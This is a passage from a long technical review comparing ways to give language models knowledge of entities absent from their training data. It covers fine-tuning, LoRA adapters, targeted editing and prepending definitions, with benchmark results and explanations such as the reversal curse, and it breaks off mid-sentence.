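# Teaching language models about new entities: weight updates, definitions in the prompt, and what each costs as entities accumulate

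## What does it mean for a language model to know a new entity?

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a fixed body of text and release it some months after gathering that text. The model has no information about anything that appeared after the text was gathered, such as a newly elected minister, a phone that went on sale last week or yesterday's hurricane. Researchers use the terms "new entities" and "emerging entities" for people, products, events, works and other named things that are absent from a model's training text. Someone who wants a model to handle such an entity can either change the model itself, by training or editing it, or leave it unchanged and add a short definition to the text it reads whenever a question about the entity comes up.

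A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Common words are single tokens, and rare words are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of the musician Chuck Mangione, whose first name is one token and whose last name is two, "Mang" and "ione". A new name is therefore usually an unfamiliar sequence of existing tokens that also occur in other words.

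Given some tokens, the model uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training sets the weights. A training algorithm checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in a piece of real text, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After enough text, the weights hold a good deal of factual knowledge, because continuing a sentence like "The capital of France is" correctly takes some knowledge of geography. Developers then train the model further to make it a usable assistant, as Anthropic describes for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The prompt, which is the text a user sends plus anything the developer adds to it, influences the current answer without changing the weights.

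### Where a model's knowledge stops

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. A single date is a simplification. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data run to July 2025 but whose knowledge is most reliable only up to January 2025. The gap probably arises because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data cover the last months thinly. The dates can be much further apart. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a declared cutoff of July 2024, a measured cutoff of September 2023, and September 2021 as the date the model outputs when asked for its cutoff.

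More recently, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on monthly batches of multiple-choice questions about financial facts to find the month in which accuracy reaches its lower level. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an official cutoff in mid-February 2026, that month was June, so official dates can err in either direction. In another test, Sol was given only a company and a quarter and asked for the earnings per share. Its answers were close enough to count as correct for 87% of the results disclosed before the decline began and 31% of those disclosed after it ended. An older control model lost about nine points on the same questions, so some of the drop comes from harder questions, but most of it looks like missing knowledge.

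An entity's date is also a poor guide to whether a model knows it. The model in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) answered none of 324 questions about drugs that US regulators approved from 2024 to 2026, against 53% for household drugs such as Tylenol. It also scored 0 of 14 on Rocket Lab missions from before 2024, and 0 of 5 on winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics back to 2016, including Andrew Wiles. Some of the gap was due to obscurity. Careful experimenters therefore test whether a model knows an entity before treating it as new. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes one way to do this, which is to ask the model about each entity's attributes (for a film, the director, release date and cast) and sort entities into known and unknown by the accuracy of its answers.

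The best recent figures on things that really are new concern vocabulary. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean coinages, dated each one, and asked 21 models for one-sentence definitions. From the word alone, the 13 proprietary models defined on average 34.7% of the words coined before their cutoff and 11.1% of those coined after it. One sentence showing the word in use added about 20 points for the later words, which still left two thirds of them without a correct definition. Models with later cutoffs scored higher across coinage years, but each of five models examined more closely could define only 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year. When three of the models could use web search, their scores on post-cutoff words rose to between 52% and 70%, a big gain, though measured on samples of about 50 words each.

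The collection procedure gathered words and screened out proper names, so the percentages don't carry over directly to named entities. A reader can guess the meaning of some coinages from their parts, which is presumably one reason the 11.1% isn't closer to zero. Names vary a lot in how much a reader can guess. A reader can tell that "Dixie Fire" is probably a fire, but not that "Cravity" is a South Korean boy band.

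### Four ways to supply a definition

Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new text and may change every weight in the model.

Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter changes far fewer numbers than training the whole model. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, added beside a weight matrix W. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and for an input x the layer outputs Wx + BAx. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. The adapter is small because A and B share a narrow inner dimension, the rank r. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The share can be even smaller for a whole model. The rank-4 adapter that *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 4.5 million trainable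 numbers, 0.048% of the total. After training, the developer can permanently add BA into W, and the adapted model then takes no more computation to run than the original, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes.

Whether such a small change can match full fine-tuning depends on the task. In one study reviewed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA scored about two points lower than full fine-tuning on average across more than 100 language tasks. In another, on code and mathematics, adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed clearly worse than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank to 256 closed that gap for instruction tuning but not for continued training on raw text. Training text about new entities can be either instruction data or raw text.

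Targeted editing aims to alter one fact and leave the rest alone by changing a few chosen weights. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) describes two such methods, ROME and MEMIT, as treating parts of the network as a store of keys and values and rewriting the value that belongs to a given subject.

Prepending puts the definition in the prompt, before the question. The model's weights don't change, and the effect lasts only as long as the definition stays in the prompt.

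### Reciting, rephrasing and inferring

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) formalized the problem in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* Each test example has an entity e, a definition d, a probe sentence x that mentions the entity, and a correct completion y. A model with weights θ assigns the completion probability p(y | x; θ). An update method receives only e and d, not the probe or its answer, which distinguishes the task from earlier work on editing. The method produces new weights θ′ and succeeds if p(y | x; θ′) is higher than p(y | x; θ). Prepending the definition to the probe keeps θ and computes p(y | d, x; θ) instead.

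Onoe and colleagues use the running example of *Dracula*, which the definition introduces as a drama horror television serial developed by Mark Gatiss. After an update, a model might recite the definition, completing "developed by" with "Mark Gatiss". It might also answer a paraphrase, such as who created the series. Research on editing had mostly tested this second ability, which only requires the model to give an answer stated in the update when the question is worded differently. Onoe and colleagues instead test the model with "Dracula makes me feel ___" and options that include "scared", "athletic" and "brave". The definition doesn't mention feelings, so to prefer "scared" the model has to combine the new fact with what its weights already encode about horror. This is propagation, the use of a taught fact in inferences that the taught text does not state.

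A model can learn to recite a new fact without getting better at propagating it to questions that depend on it. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained a Llama model of about one billion parameters on single new facts and then asked questions about them. When the fact contained the answer word for word, full training raised the score from 11.6% to 76.0%. When it did not, the score fell from 9.2% to 7.8%, while prepending the fact to the question without training gave 22.4%. Even that score is low, partly because the questions often require a second, obscure fact. For example, a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister still cannot name the prime minister's siblings if it doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are.

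### How researchers score an update

Accuracy is the share of probes on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. It requires a list of options, so for free text researchers use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, so lower is better. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the correct answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. If a definition raises the 1/8 to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2. Models that split text into different tokens have perplexities on different scales, so the useful comparison is between the same model before and after it learns about the entity.

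An update can also damage a model's behaviour on unrelated entities. Specificity is the extent to which that behaviour stays the same. If a model answers 40 of 100 probes about other entities correctly before the update and 34 afterwards, specificity has fallen by six points. When the measure is perplexity, a loss of specificity appears as a rise on unrelated sentences, say from 26.0 to 26.5. Prepending a definition scores as free of side effects in these tests because the *Dracula* definition is never added to a question about earthquakes. This assumes a system that always picks the right definition.

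Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole output distributions, p and q, by summing p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. It is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model gives "scared" a probability of 0.8 and "bored" 0.2 with the definition in its prompt, and 0.5 each without it. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.22, so the order matters. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a model to reduce this divergence, so that its predictions without the definition moved towards its predictions with it. KL divergence can also measure an update's side effects. Liu and colleagues penalised divergence between the model before and after an update on questions unrelated to the new fact.

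### Two test sets

Entity Cloze By Date, which Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built from Wikipedia, is the more realistic of the two test sets in the 2023 comparison. They selected entities whose date of origin in the database Wikidata, such as a launch or announcement date, falls between 2017 and 2021, and whose article has at least 500 words. They used the article's first paragraph as the definition. From the rest of the article they took sentences that name the entity and blanked out a short span starting within ten words after the name, so that a model reading left to right has processed the name before it must fill the gap. In one example, "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram ___", the answer is "DNA inside the cell". The test set contains about 35,000 of these masked sentences, covering 2,106 entities. It excludes people, because a person's year of birth is a poor guide to when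 they became known.

Replacing the name with "the entity" in sentences about well-known subjects raised the median perplexity of the blanks by 32%, which is decent evidence that the blanks depend on the entity's name. It doesn't show that a definition would help, and often a definition can't. For example, a one-sentence description of the 2019 Albania earthquake is unlikely to reveal that the epicentre "was about 30" kilometres from Tirana. The 2023 study used 1,000 examples on 208 entities from 2020 and 2021, and the definition contained the answer in only 29 of those examples.

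Entity Inferences, which Onoe and colleagues wrote by hand for the 2023 study, removes that difficulty. It has 170 examples about 85 entities. Some entities are real television shows and natural disasters, and others are invented people, such as a film director named Leighanna Smith, whom no training text can have covered. Each example comes with 6 to 12 possible answers. Some examples test what the definition states, such as a show's genre, and others test common sense about the entity, such as that people watch a show rather than eat it. In 92 of the 170, the correct answer appears word for word in the definition, so a method that only copies from the definition can still score respectably. The set is also small enough that each example is worth 0.6 of a percentage point.

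Accuracy on probes and side effects on other entities are therefore fairly easy to measure, at least for one entity at a time. In the 2023 study, every fine-tuning run started from the original model, so the updates never built on one another. Behaviour as entities accumulate has to be measured separately, as does the computation each method needs. Fine-tuning requires computation for each update, before anyone asks a question. Prepending lengthens the prompt and so adds computation to every question, though storing already processed text in a KV cache can save part of it. Onoe and colleagues did not count prepending as a solution because they said it scales poorly, but they gave no figures to support this.

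## How do fine-tuning, editing and prepending compare for one entity at a time?

The 2023 study by Onoe and colleagues is still the most complete comparison on single new entities. It tested three models, all tiny by current standards. GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) predict text from left to right, as chatbots do. T5-large (770 million) fills in blanks using the words on both sides.

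Each update started from the original weights, which favours the methods that change weights, because no update can interfere with an earlier one.

The experimenters fine-tuned models on the definition sentence in two ways, updating either all the weights or only the last layer. On GPT-Neo and T5 they also tried MEND, a hypernetwork (a second network that turns the fine-tuning gradient into a one-step edit of the first network's weights). On GPT2-XL they tried ROME, the targeted edit that rewrites the value stored for a subject. They included prepending mainly to show how much a model could gain from the definition.

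### Multiple-choice questions

These are the accuracies on Entity Inferences, in per cent. The figures in brackets are specificity scores, or accuracy on questions about similar entities. Prepending does not change the specificity scores.

| Method | GPT-Neo | T5-large | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.1 (34.1) | 42.9 (42.9) | 32.9 (32.9) |
| Full fine-tuning | 57.7 (18.3) | 64.7 (38.2) | 62.9 (24.1) |
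| Last-layer fine-tuning | 48.8 (16.4) | 52.9 (43.9) | 46.5 (35.4) |
| MEND | 41.8 (34.4) | 43.5 (42.7) | – |
| ROME | – | – | 54.3 (29.9) |
| Definition prepended | 60.0 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Another entity's definition prepended | 27.7 | 42.4 | 26.5 |

Guessing among ten or so options would give about 10%, so the original models already got something from the wording of the questions.

Full fine-tuning raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 34.1% to 57.7%, compared with 60.0% when the definition was prepended, a difference of four questions out of 170. On GPT2-XL the difference was two questions. Every figure comes from a single run, so the results for these two models are effectively ties. Only T5 showed a clear advantage for prepending, at fifteen questions.

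On this test set, the methods differ most in how much they reduce specificity, the model's accuracy on other entities. Full fine-tuning cut GPT-Neo's specificity from 34.1% to 18.3%. This is probably because training on one definition makes its words more likely everywhere, so a model trained on the definition of a horror serial becomes more likely to call other programmes horror serials too. Changing fewer weights did not reliably reduce the damage. Training only the last layer helped GPT-Neo less than full fine-tuning did and lowered its specificity slightly more, although specificity rose a little on the other two models.

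MEND did almost no damage, but its gains were also small, at 7.7 points on GPT-Neo and one more correct answer on T5. ROME raised GPT2-XL's score by 21.4 points and lowered its specificity by 3.0, both smaller changes than full fine-tuning's 30.0 and 8.8. These differences are calculated from the raw scores. Onoe and colleagues printed a gain of 23.5 and a loss of 2.0 for ROME, which are inconsistent with the scores beside them, but the methods rank the same with either set of figures.

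### Sentences from Wikipedia

Fine-tuning did much worse on the real sentences of Entity Cloze By Date. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-Neo | T5-large | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8 | 17.0 | 42.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.8 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 38.7 | 17.0 | 42.8 |
| MEND | 48.6 | 17.3 | – |
| Definition prepended | 22.5 | 12.4 | 26.6 |
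| Another entity's definition prepended | 55.1 | 15.8 | 56.3 |

Prepending the definition lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity by 42%, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 5%. For GPT2-XL, the reductions were 38% and 8%. For T5, prepending lowered perplexity by 27% and fine-tuning did not lower it. MEND raised GPT-Neo's perplexity by a quarter compared with no update. ROME produced perplexities above 100, and the experimenters left it out of their results because the sentences don't fit its input format.

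Stronger training did not help GPT-Neo. It was worth testing because the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was more than a hundred times lower here than on the multiple-choice set, and specificity hardly changed. The experimenters also trained the model at ten times that rate for up to eight passes over the definition. Longer training raised perplexity on unrelated entities, as expected, but also on the target sentences.

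They also assembled an easier set of 152 Wikipedia sentences whose missing words appear verbatim in the definition. On this set, full fine-tuning took GPT-Neo from 21.1 to 12.1 and MEND took it to 12.6, both large improvements, but prepending took it to 3.2. So even when copying is enough, a small left-to-right model copied far better from its prompt than from its weights. T5 stayed at 14.3 after fine-tuning, probably because it is trained to restore a random span of one to five tokens blanked out of the definition, and that span often isn't the one tested.

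### What the controls rule out

A prepended definition could help for reasons unrelated to its content, for example by making the prompt look more like an encyclopedia. To check this, Onoe and colleagues prepended the definition of another, randomly chosen entity. On the Wikipedia sentences, this raised GPT-Neo's perplexity from 38.8 to 55.1, so the benefit of the right definition comes from what it says about the entity. For T5, a random definition lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.8. That drop is about a quarter of the 4.6-point gain from the right definition, so that part of the gain has nothing to do with knowing the entity.

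On the easier sentences, T5's perplexity was 13.6 with both the right definition and a random one, although every right definition contains the answer. Either T5 was bad at copying from a prepended sentence in this format or something went wrong in the test. This result is a reason not to rely on the T5 perplexities.

Another control trained GPT-Neo directly on the test sentence, including the answer, to give a rough upper bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. The model learned the answers easily, so the weights can take in the missing information within a few updates, but training on the definition doesn't add it. Fine-tuning and MEND both came reasonably close to this bound on the easier Wikipedia sentences but fell far short on the full Wikipedia set. On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning could match prepending, but both remained considerably short of the bound.

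Onoe and colleagues favour word overlap as the explanation. They split the test items by whether the definition contains the answer, and fine-tuning improved performance on the items where it does. Only 29 of the 1,000 sentences in the Wikipedia set meet that condition, and for most of the others the change was close to zero. Results on Entity Inferences looked slightly better, with some improvement even where the definition doesn't contain the answer.

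Prepending also worked better on Wikipedia sentences when the definition contained the answer, and the difference was even larger than for fine-tuning. The headline drop from 38.8 to 22.5 shows that the definition helps a model predict text about the entity, but it doesn't measure reasoning, and much of it may come from a minority of sentences that improved a lot. The 29 sentences whose answers appear verbatim in the definition are too few to account for most of the drop. If they improved as much as the easier set did, they would explain only a small part of it.

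Partial overlap was less informative. The experimenters grouped items by the share of words common to the definition and the test sentence. On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning helped more as that share rose. On the Wikipedia sentences, they found almost no relation, perhaps because completing those sentences often requires information that no definition would provide, even if it used similar words.

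### How far the 2023 result reaches

The editing methods did poorly partly because the examples didn't fit the format they require. ROME requires a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome", and the experimenters used a single word as the subject. For *Tale of the Nine Tailed*, a South Korean television drama, the subject was "Tale" and the object was "drama". For the 2020 UEFA Super Cup, a football match, the subject was "UEFA" and the object was "was the". That edit attaches "was the" to European football's governing body, so it can teach the model little about the match.

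A few text samples suggest that ROME also works poorly when both the subject and the object of an edit are new. After an edit stating that the invented executive Lawrence Palmer runs Apple, GPT2-XL wrote that Palmer was famous for designing Macintosh computers, which is a sensible inference. When the edit said that Palmer runs the invented company State Powers, the model wrote about a role in a television series. When it said that Steve Jobs runs State Powers, the model wrote something plausible about energy. Three samples prove little, but new entities tend to combine an unfamiliar name with an unfamiliar setting.

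MEND was also used outside its intended purpose, which is to change single facts rather than add a whole definition.

A smaller worry is that GPT-Neo's training text, collected during 2020, may mention a few of the entities, since some date from early that year. That would make the original model look better than it should, but it wouldn't explain why prepending did so well.

The larger limits are that the models were small, each entity came with one sentence of training text, and nobody repeated the runs. The gap on the Wikipedia sentences is big enough that some noise wouldn't erase it, and it appears on both left-to-right models. The 2023 experiments don't show whether it would persist with larger models or better training text.

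### Larger models still memorise more than they can use

Later studies together test most of the 2023 design's weak points, though none repeats it with real new entities on a frontier model. In these studies, prepending still beats training wherever a question needs inference. On plain recall the gap is much smaller, and training sometimes does better.

Scale alone didn't remove the problem. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services on models far larger than GPT-Neo. One dataset had 50 questions drawn from news articles of September 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. Another had 150 facts about 25 invented people. The three OpenAI models learned 91–100% of the question-answer pairs they trained on. On reworded news questions, GPT-4o mini still scored 98%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 66% and GPT-4o to 56%. After training, one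 model correctly gave the temperature at a baseball game's first pitch as 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but gave 93 when the question was reworded.

The models did worse when a question required even simple use of a fact. After learning how much the invented people weighed, they had to say whether someone weighed over 150 pounds, or which of two people was heavier. On the first kind of question, training raised accuracy from 38% to 45% for GPT-4o mini and from 57% to 61% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 63% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On comparisons, only GPT-4o improved, by five points. Wu and colleagues reported each model's best score across all training lengths, so these figures are generous. Google's two Gemini 1.5 models memorised at most 6% of either dataset, which reflects Google's fine-tuning service more than fine-tuning in general.

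FineTuneBench doesn't test models with the facts in the prompt, so it can't measure the gap directly. However, GPT-4o had little difficulty comparing two weights stated in a prompt.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) directly compared fine-tuning on new information with putting it in the prompt, using Qwen 2.5 models from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to work out that addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Models with at least 3 billion parameters answered most questions well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models struggled even with the news in the prompt.

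Tests on small models can understate how well prepending works. Liu and colleagues switched from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for a later experiment because Qwen did much better with prepended facts.

Training can also do better than plain fine-tuning. When Park and colleagues trained each model on questions and answers it had written about the news, the larger models did nearly as well in mathematics and coding as they did with the news in the prompt. The gap stayed wider for discoveries, record-breakers and world events, the categories closest to new entities. Park and colleagues also found that training on an item sometimes made a model worse at using that item when it appeared in the prompt. Longer training often undid this, but a developer who trains on an item and also puts it in the prompt can't assume that the benefits add up.

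### Tests on recent real-world facts

Two studies compare training against retrieval, which searches a collection of texts and prepends the few that seem most relevant. Both studies train on many facts together, which is harder than teaching one entity to a fresh copy of the model. Retrieval is also harder than prepending the right definition, because the search can fail.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built over 10,000 four-option questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models with earlier cutoffs, which scored 28–33%, little better than guessing. Further training on the articles raised scores to 32–39%, while retrieval raised them to 65–75%. This resembles the 2023 result, with real post-cutoff events and models about five times larger.

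Training on questions and answers about the events scored higher still, between 81% and 88%, but the comparison isn't clean enough to reverse the 2023 result. The trained models had an extra output layer just for picking among the options, while the models with retrieval picked by the probability of a letter. Language models also wrote all the questions. Two models each wrote two questions for every short passage, and one model's questions were used for training and the other's for testing. The trained models may have learned facts from near-duplicates of the test questions, or learned what a correct option tends to look like. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can mix knowledge with format. They didn't test a model trained on questions about unrelated events, which would have shown how much of the gain came from format.

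*Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates recall from inference more clearly. Its test set, WikiDYK, has 12,290 facts that Wikipedia's editors featured in the "Did you know" section between January 2022 and April 2025. An entry can be about an old subject whose article is newly written or expanded, so the test set covers obscure facts as much as new ones. The original models could recall almost none of these facts.

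The table gives the percentage of answers that contain the correct string. "Trained" is the best of three methods: training on the raw fact, on generated questions about it, or on filling in blanks in it. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. A multi-hop question requires the model to combine the fact with something else it knows.

| Model | Recall, original | Recall, retrieval | Recall, trained | Multi-hop, retrieval | Multi-hop, trained |
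|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 21.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9 | 25.8 | 2.3 | 25.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.5 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 |

On recall, training tied with retrieval for one small model and came close for another. On questions about a different detail of the same fact, training clearly beat retrieval for both. The smaller Qwen model scored 36% after training and 27% with retrieval. On multi-hop questions, no trained model in the table reached 5%, while models using retrieval scored between 8% and 26%. Training on the raw fact was nearly useless throughout, and it lowered recall on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues trained the two larger models with LoRA and the smaller ones in full, so the larger models' poor results don't show that size hurts.

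Flan-T5, a relative of the T5 in the 2023 study, has only 770 million parameters but recalled 46% of the facts, far more than any model in the table did with retrieval. It scored under 4% on multi-hop questions, so a network can evidently store thousands of new facts in its weights and still be almost unable to combine them with other facts.

WikiDYK also suggests that prepending has side effects. On questions about facts the model had already learned, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 59% to 41% when retrieval put three articles in front of every question, presumably because the articles distracted the model. Training lowered the score by a similar amount, to between 39% and 45%.

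### Recent tests with one fact at a time

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, went back to separate training runs, as in 2023. They trained six Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for 30 passes on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. In one example, a model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then has to name the drug that targets proteins expressed in embryos.

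The models recalled 97–100% of the taught facts and answered 5–18% of the questions that required chaining two of them. Full fine-tuning memorised faster than LoRA, but accuracy on chaining questions still reached at most 61%. Accuracy was 77–98% when the question asked what two facts had in common, but the model could usually answer these without reasoning, because the answer was the same word it had memorised for each fact separately. This closely fits the overlap result from 2023. Dai and colleagues didn't compare these results with putting both facts in the prompt.

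O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) include that comparison in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, the closest recent equivalent of the 2023 design. They taught invented facts to Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and in one part of the study they tested each fact right after a single update. One fact is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. With the relevant fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions acceptably, compared with 4% without it. These figures use lenient grading, which accepts an answer that states the relevant fact even if it doesn't answer the question. Strict grading requires the actual conclusion, for example that a Zorvathine container would not stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

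Models trained repeatedly on the same statement scored 26–28 points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. They could often state the fact but not apply it. After training on 24 varied examples of the same fact, including rewordings, questions and a consequence or two, the difference shrank to 3–4 points. This held for LoRA at both model sizes and for full fine-tuning on the smaller model.

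In 2023, Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned on one sentence, repeated five or ten times, which is close to the repeated-statement training that worked badly here. Their experiments show that a bare definition is poor training material, but they probably understate what a weight update can do for a single entity with better training text.

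## Why does training on a definition teach a model to repeat it but not to use it?

Fine-tuning on a text adjusts how the model predicts the next token after the specific token sequences in that text. A one-sentence definition contains only a few such sequences, and most questions about the entity begin differently. This explains much of the gap between reciting a fact and using it, and why the same sentence works much better in the prompt.

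### One definition, two routes

Take a shortened version of the earlier example: "Dracula is a drama horror television serial developed by Mark Gatiss." Fine-tuning on this sentence minimises the loss

L = −Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ),

where tᵢ is the i-th token and θ stands for the weights. One term in the sum is for "Gatiss" after everything up to "developed by Mark". If the model first gives "Gatiss" a probability of 0.001, that term is 6.9. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the term is 0.1.

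"Dracula" comes first in the sentence, so no term in the loss measures how well the model predicts "Dracula" from "Mark Gatiss". Training therefore doesn't directly teach the model to answer "Which horror serial did Mark Gatiss develop?" The loss also has no term for predictions about frightened viewers, and it doesn't depend on which earlier tokens the model uses to make a prediction. Linking "Gatiss" to the name "Dracula" lowers the loss, but so does linking "Gatiss" to the phrase "horror television serial developed by", which doesn't help when someone asks who made *Dracula*.

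With the definition in the prompt, the model can use attention instead. In each layer, it computes a key and a value for every token, plus a query for the token it is processing. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. When a question about Gatiss follows the definition, "Gatiss" in the question can match "Gatiss" in the definition, and the model can copy "Dracula" from a few tokens away. The order of the names in the definition hardly matters because both come before the question.

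When the definition is in the prompt, attention can bring in "horror" at an early layer for "Dracula makes me feel ___", and later layers can then work out how horror affects viewers. A fine-tuned model first has to retrieve "horror" from its weights, and may have few layers left to use it. This is a plausible reason why inference suffers more than recall, though the experiments below mostly test what training stores and which cues retrieve it.

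### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that what a model learns in training depends strongly on word order. They trained GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities. The name always came first in 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order.

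The largest model, with 175 billion weights, produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time when new prompts kept the trained order. The description score was lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly. When the prompts reversed the order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%. For facts taught name first, the model also gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. There was no statistically significant difference between the two in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes.

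Berglund and colleagues tried training on more data, with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each fact. They also added other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, in case the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The reversed scores still stayed at or near zero. Yet when the statement was in the prompt, even the smallest model, with 350 million weights, reversed it correctly at least 97% of the time. That test was easy, because the prompt had one relevant statement and three worked examples, but it shows that the models could reverse a statement they were given in the prompt.

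The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This gap could arise because GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama models without that training showed the same pattern.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. The update depends only on predicting B from A, so it need not change the representation of B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes part of the problem to the training objective.

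If that is right, training on the missing direction should help, and it does. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on each text both forwards and backwards, with chosen strings such as entity names kept intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only forwards. The reversal curse is a practical problem for new entities because people often remember what something is and ask for its name.

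### What the model attaches the fact to

A model can also fail in the trained direction if it has linked the fact to the wrong cue. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but whose questions were not.

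| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but couldn't reliably answer questions about the facts in them, even with larger models or more than a thousand repetitions. Most of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which always appeared straight after the name and which the models got right a third of the time.

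Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's internal state at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

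This fits the loss calculation. When the words around a fact keep changing, the person's name is the only cue that predicts the fact every time, so linking the fact to the name reduces the loss most. Training on varied text about some people also helped the models answer questions about people who had only one biography. Commercial models have already been trained on varied text about millions of people, which should help them learn new entities. The small models here were trained only on biographies, so the 9.7% probably overstates how badly a large model would do after training on one definition.

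Varying the training texts does not solve the reversal problem unless some of them put the attributes before the name. In a later part of the same project, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models scored close to 0% at identifying a person from their attributes, even when the models had stored those attributes perfectly.

### How a fact gets into the weights

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process during training. They trained a model with about 44 million weights on similar invented biographies and tested it on unseen sentences about each person.

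The model first learned which answers were common overall, for example which words are names of universities. Its performance then stopped improving for a while before it learned facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed for recall. Earlier research suggests that a model combines the tokens of a name in its first layer, looks up facts about that name in its feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately), and uses attention near the end to select the fact needed to answer a question. Until that last attention pattern forms, the error signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau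 disappeared.

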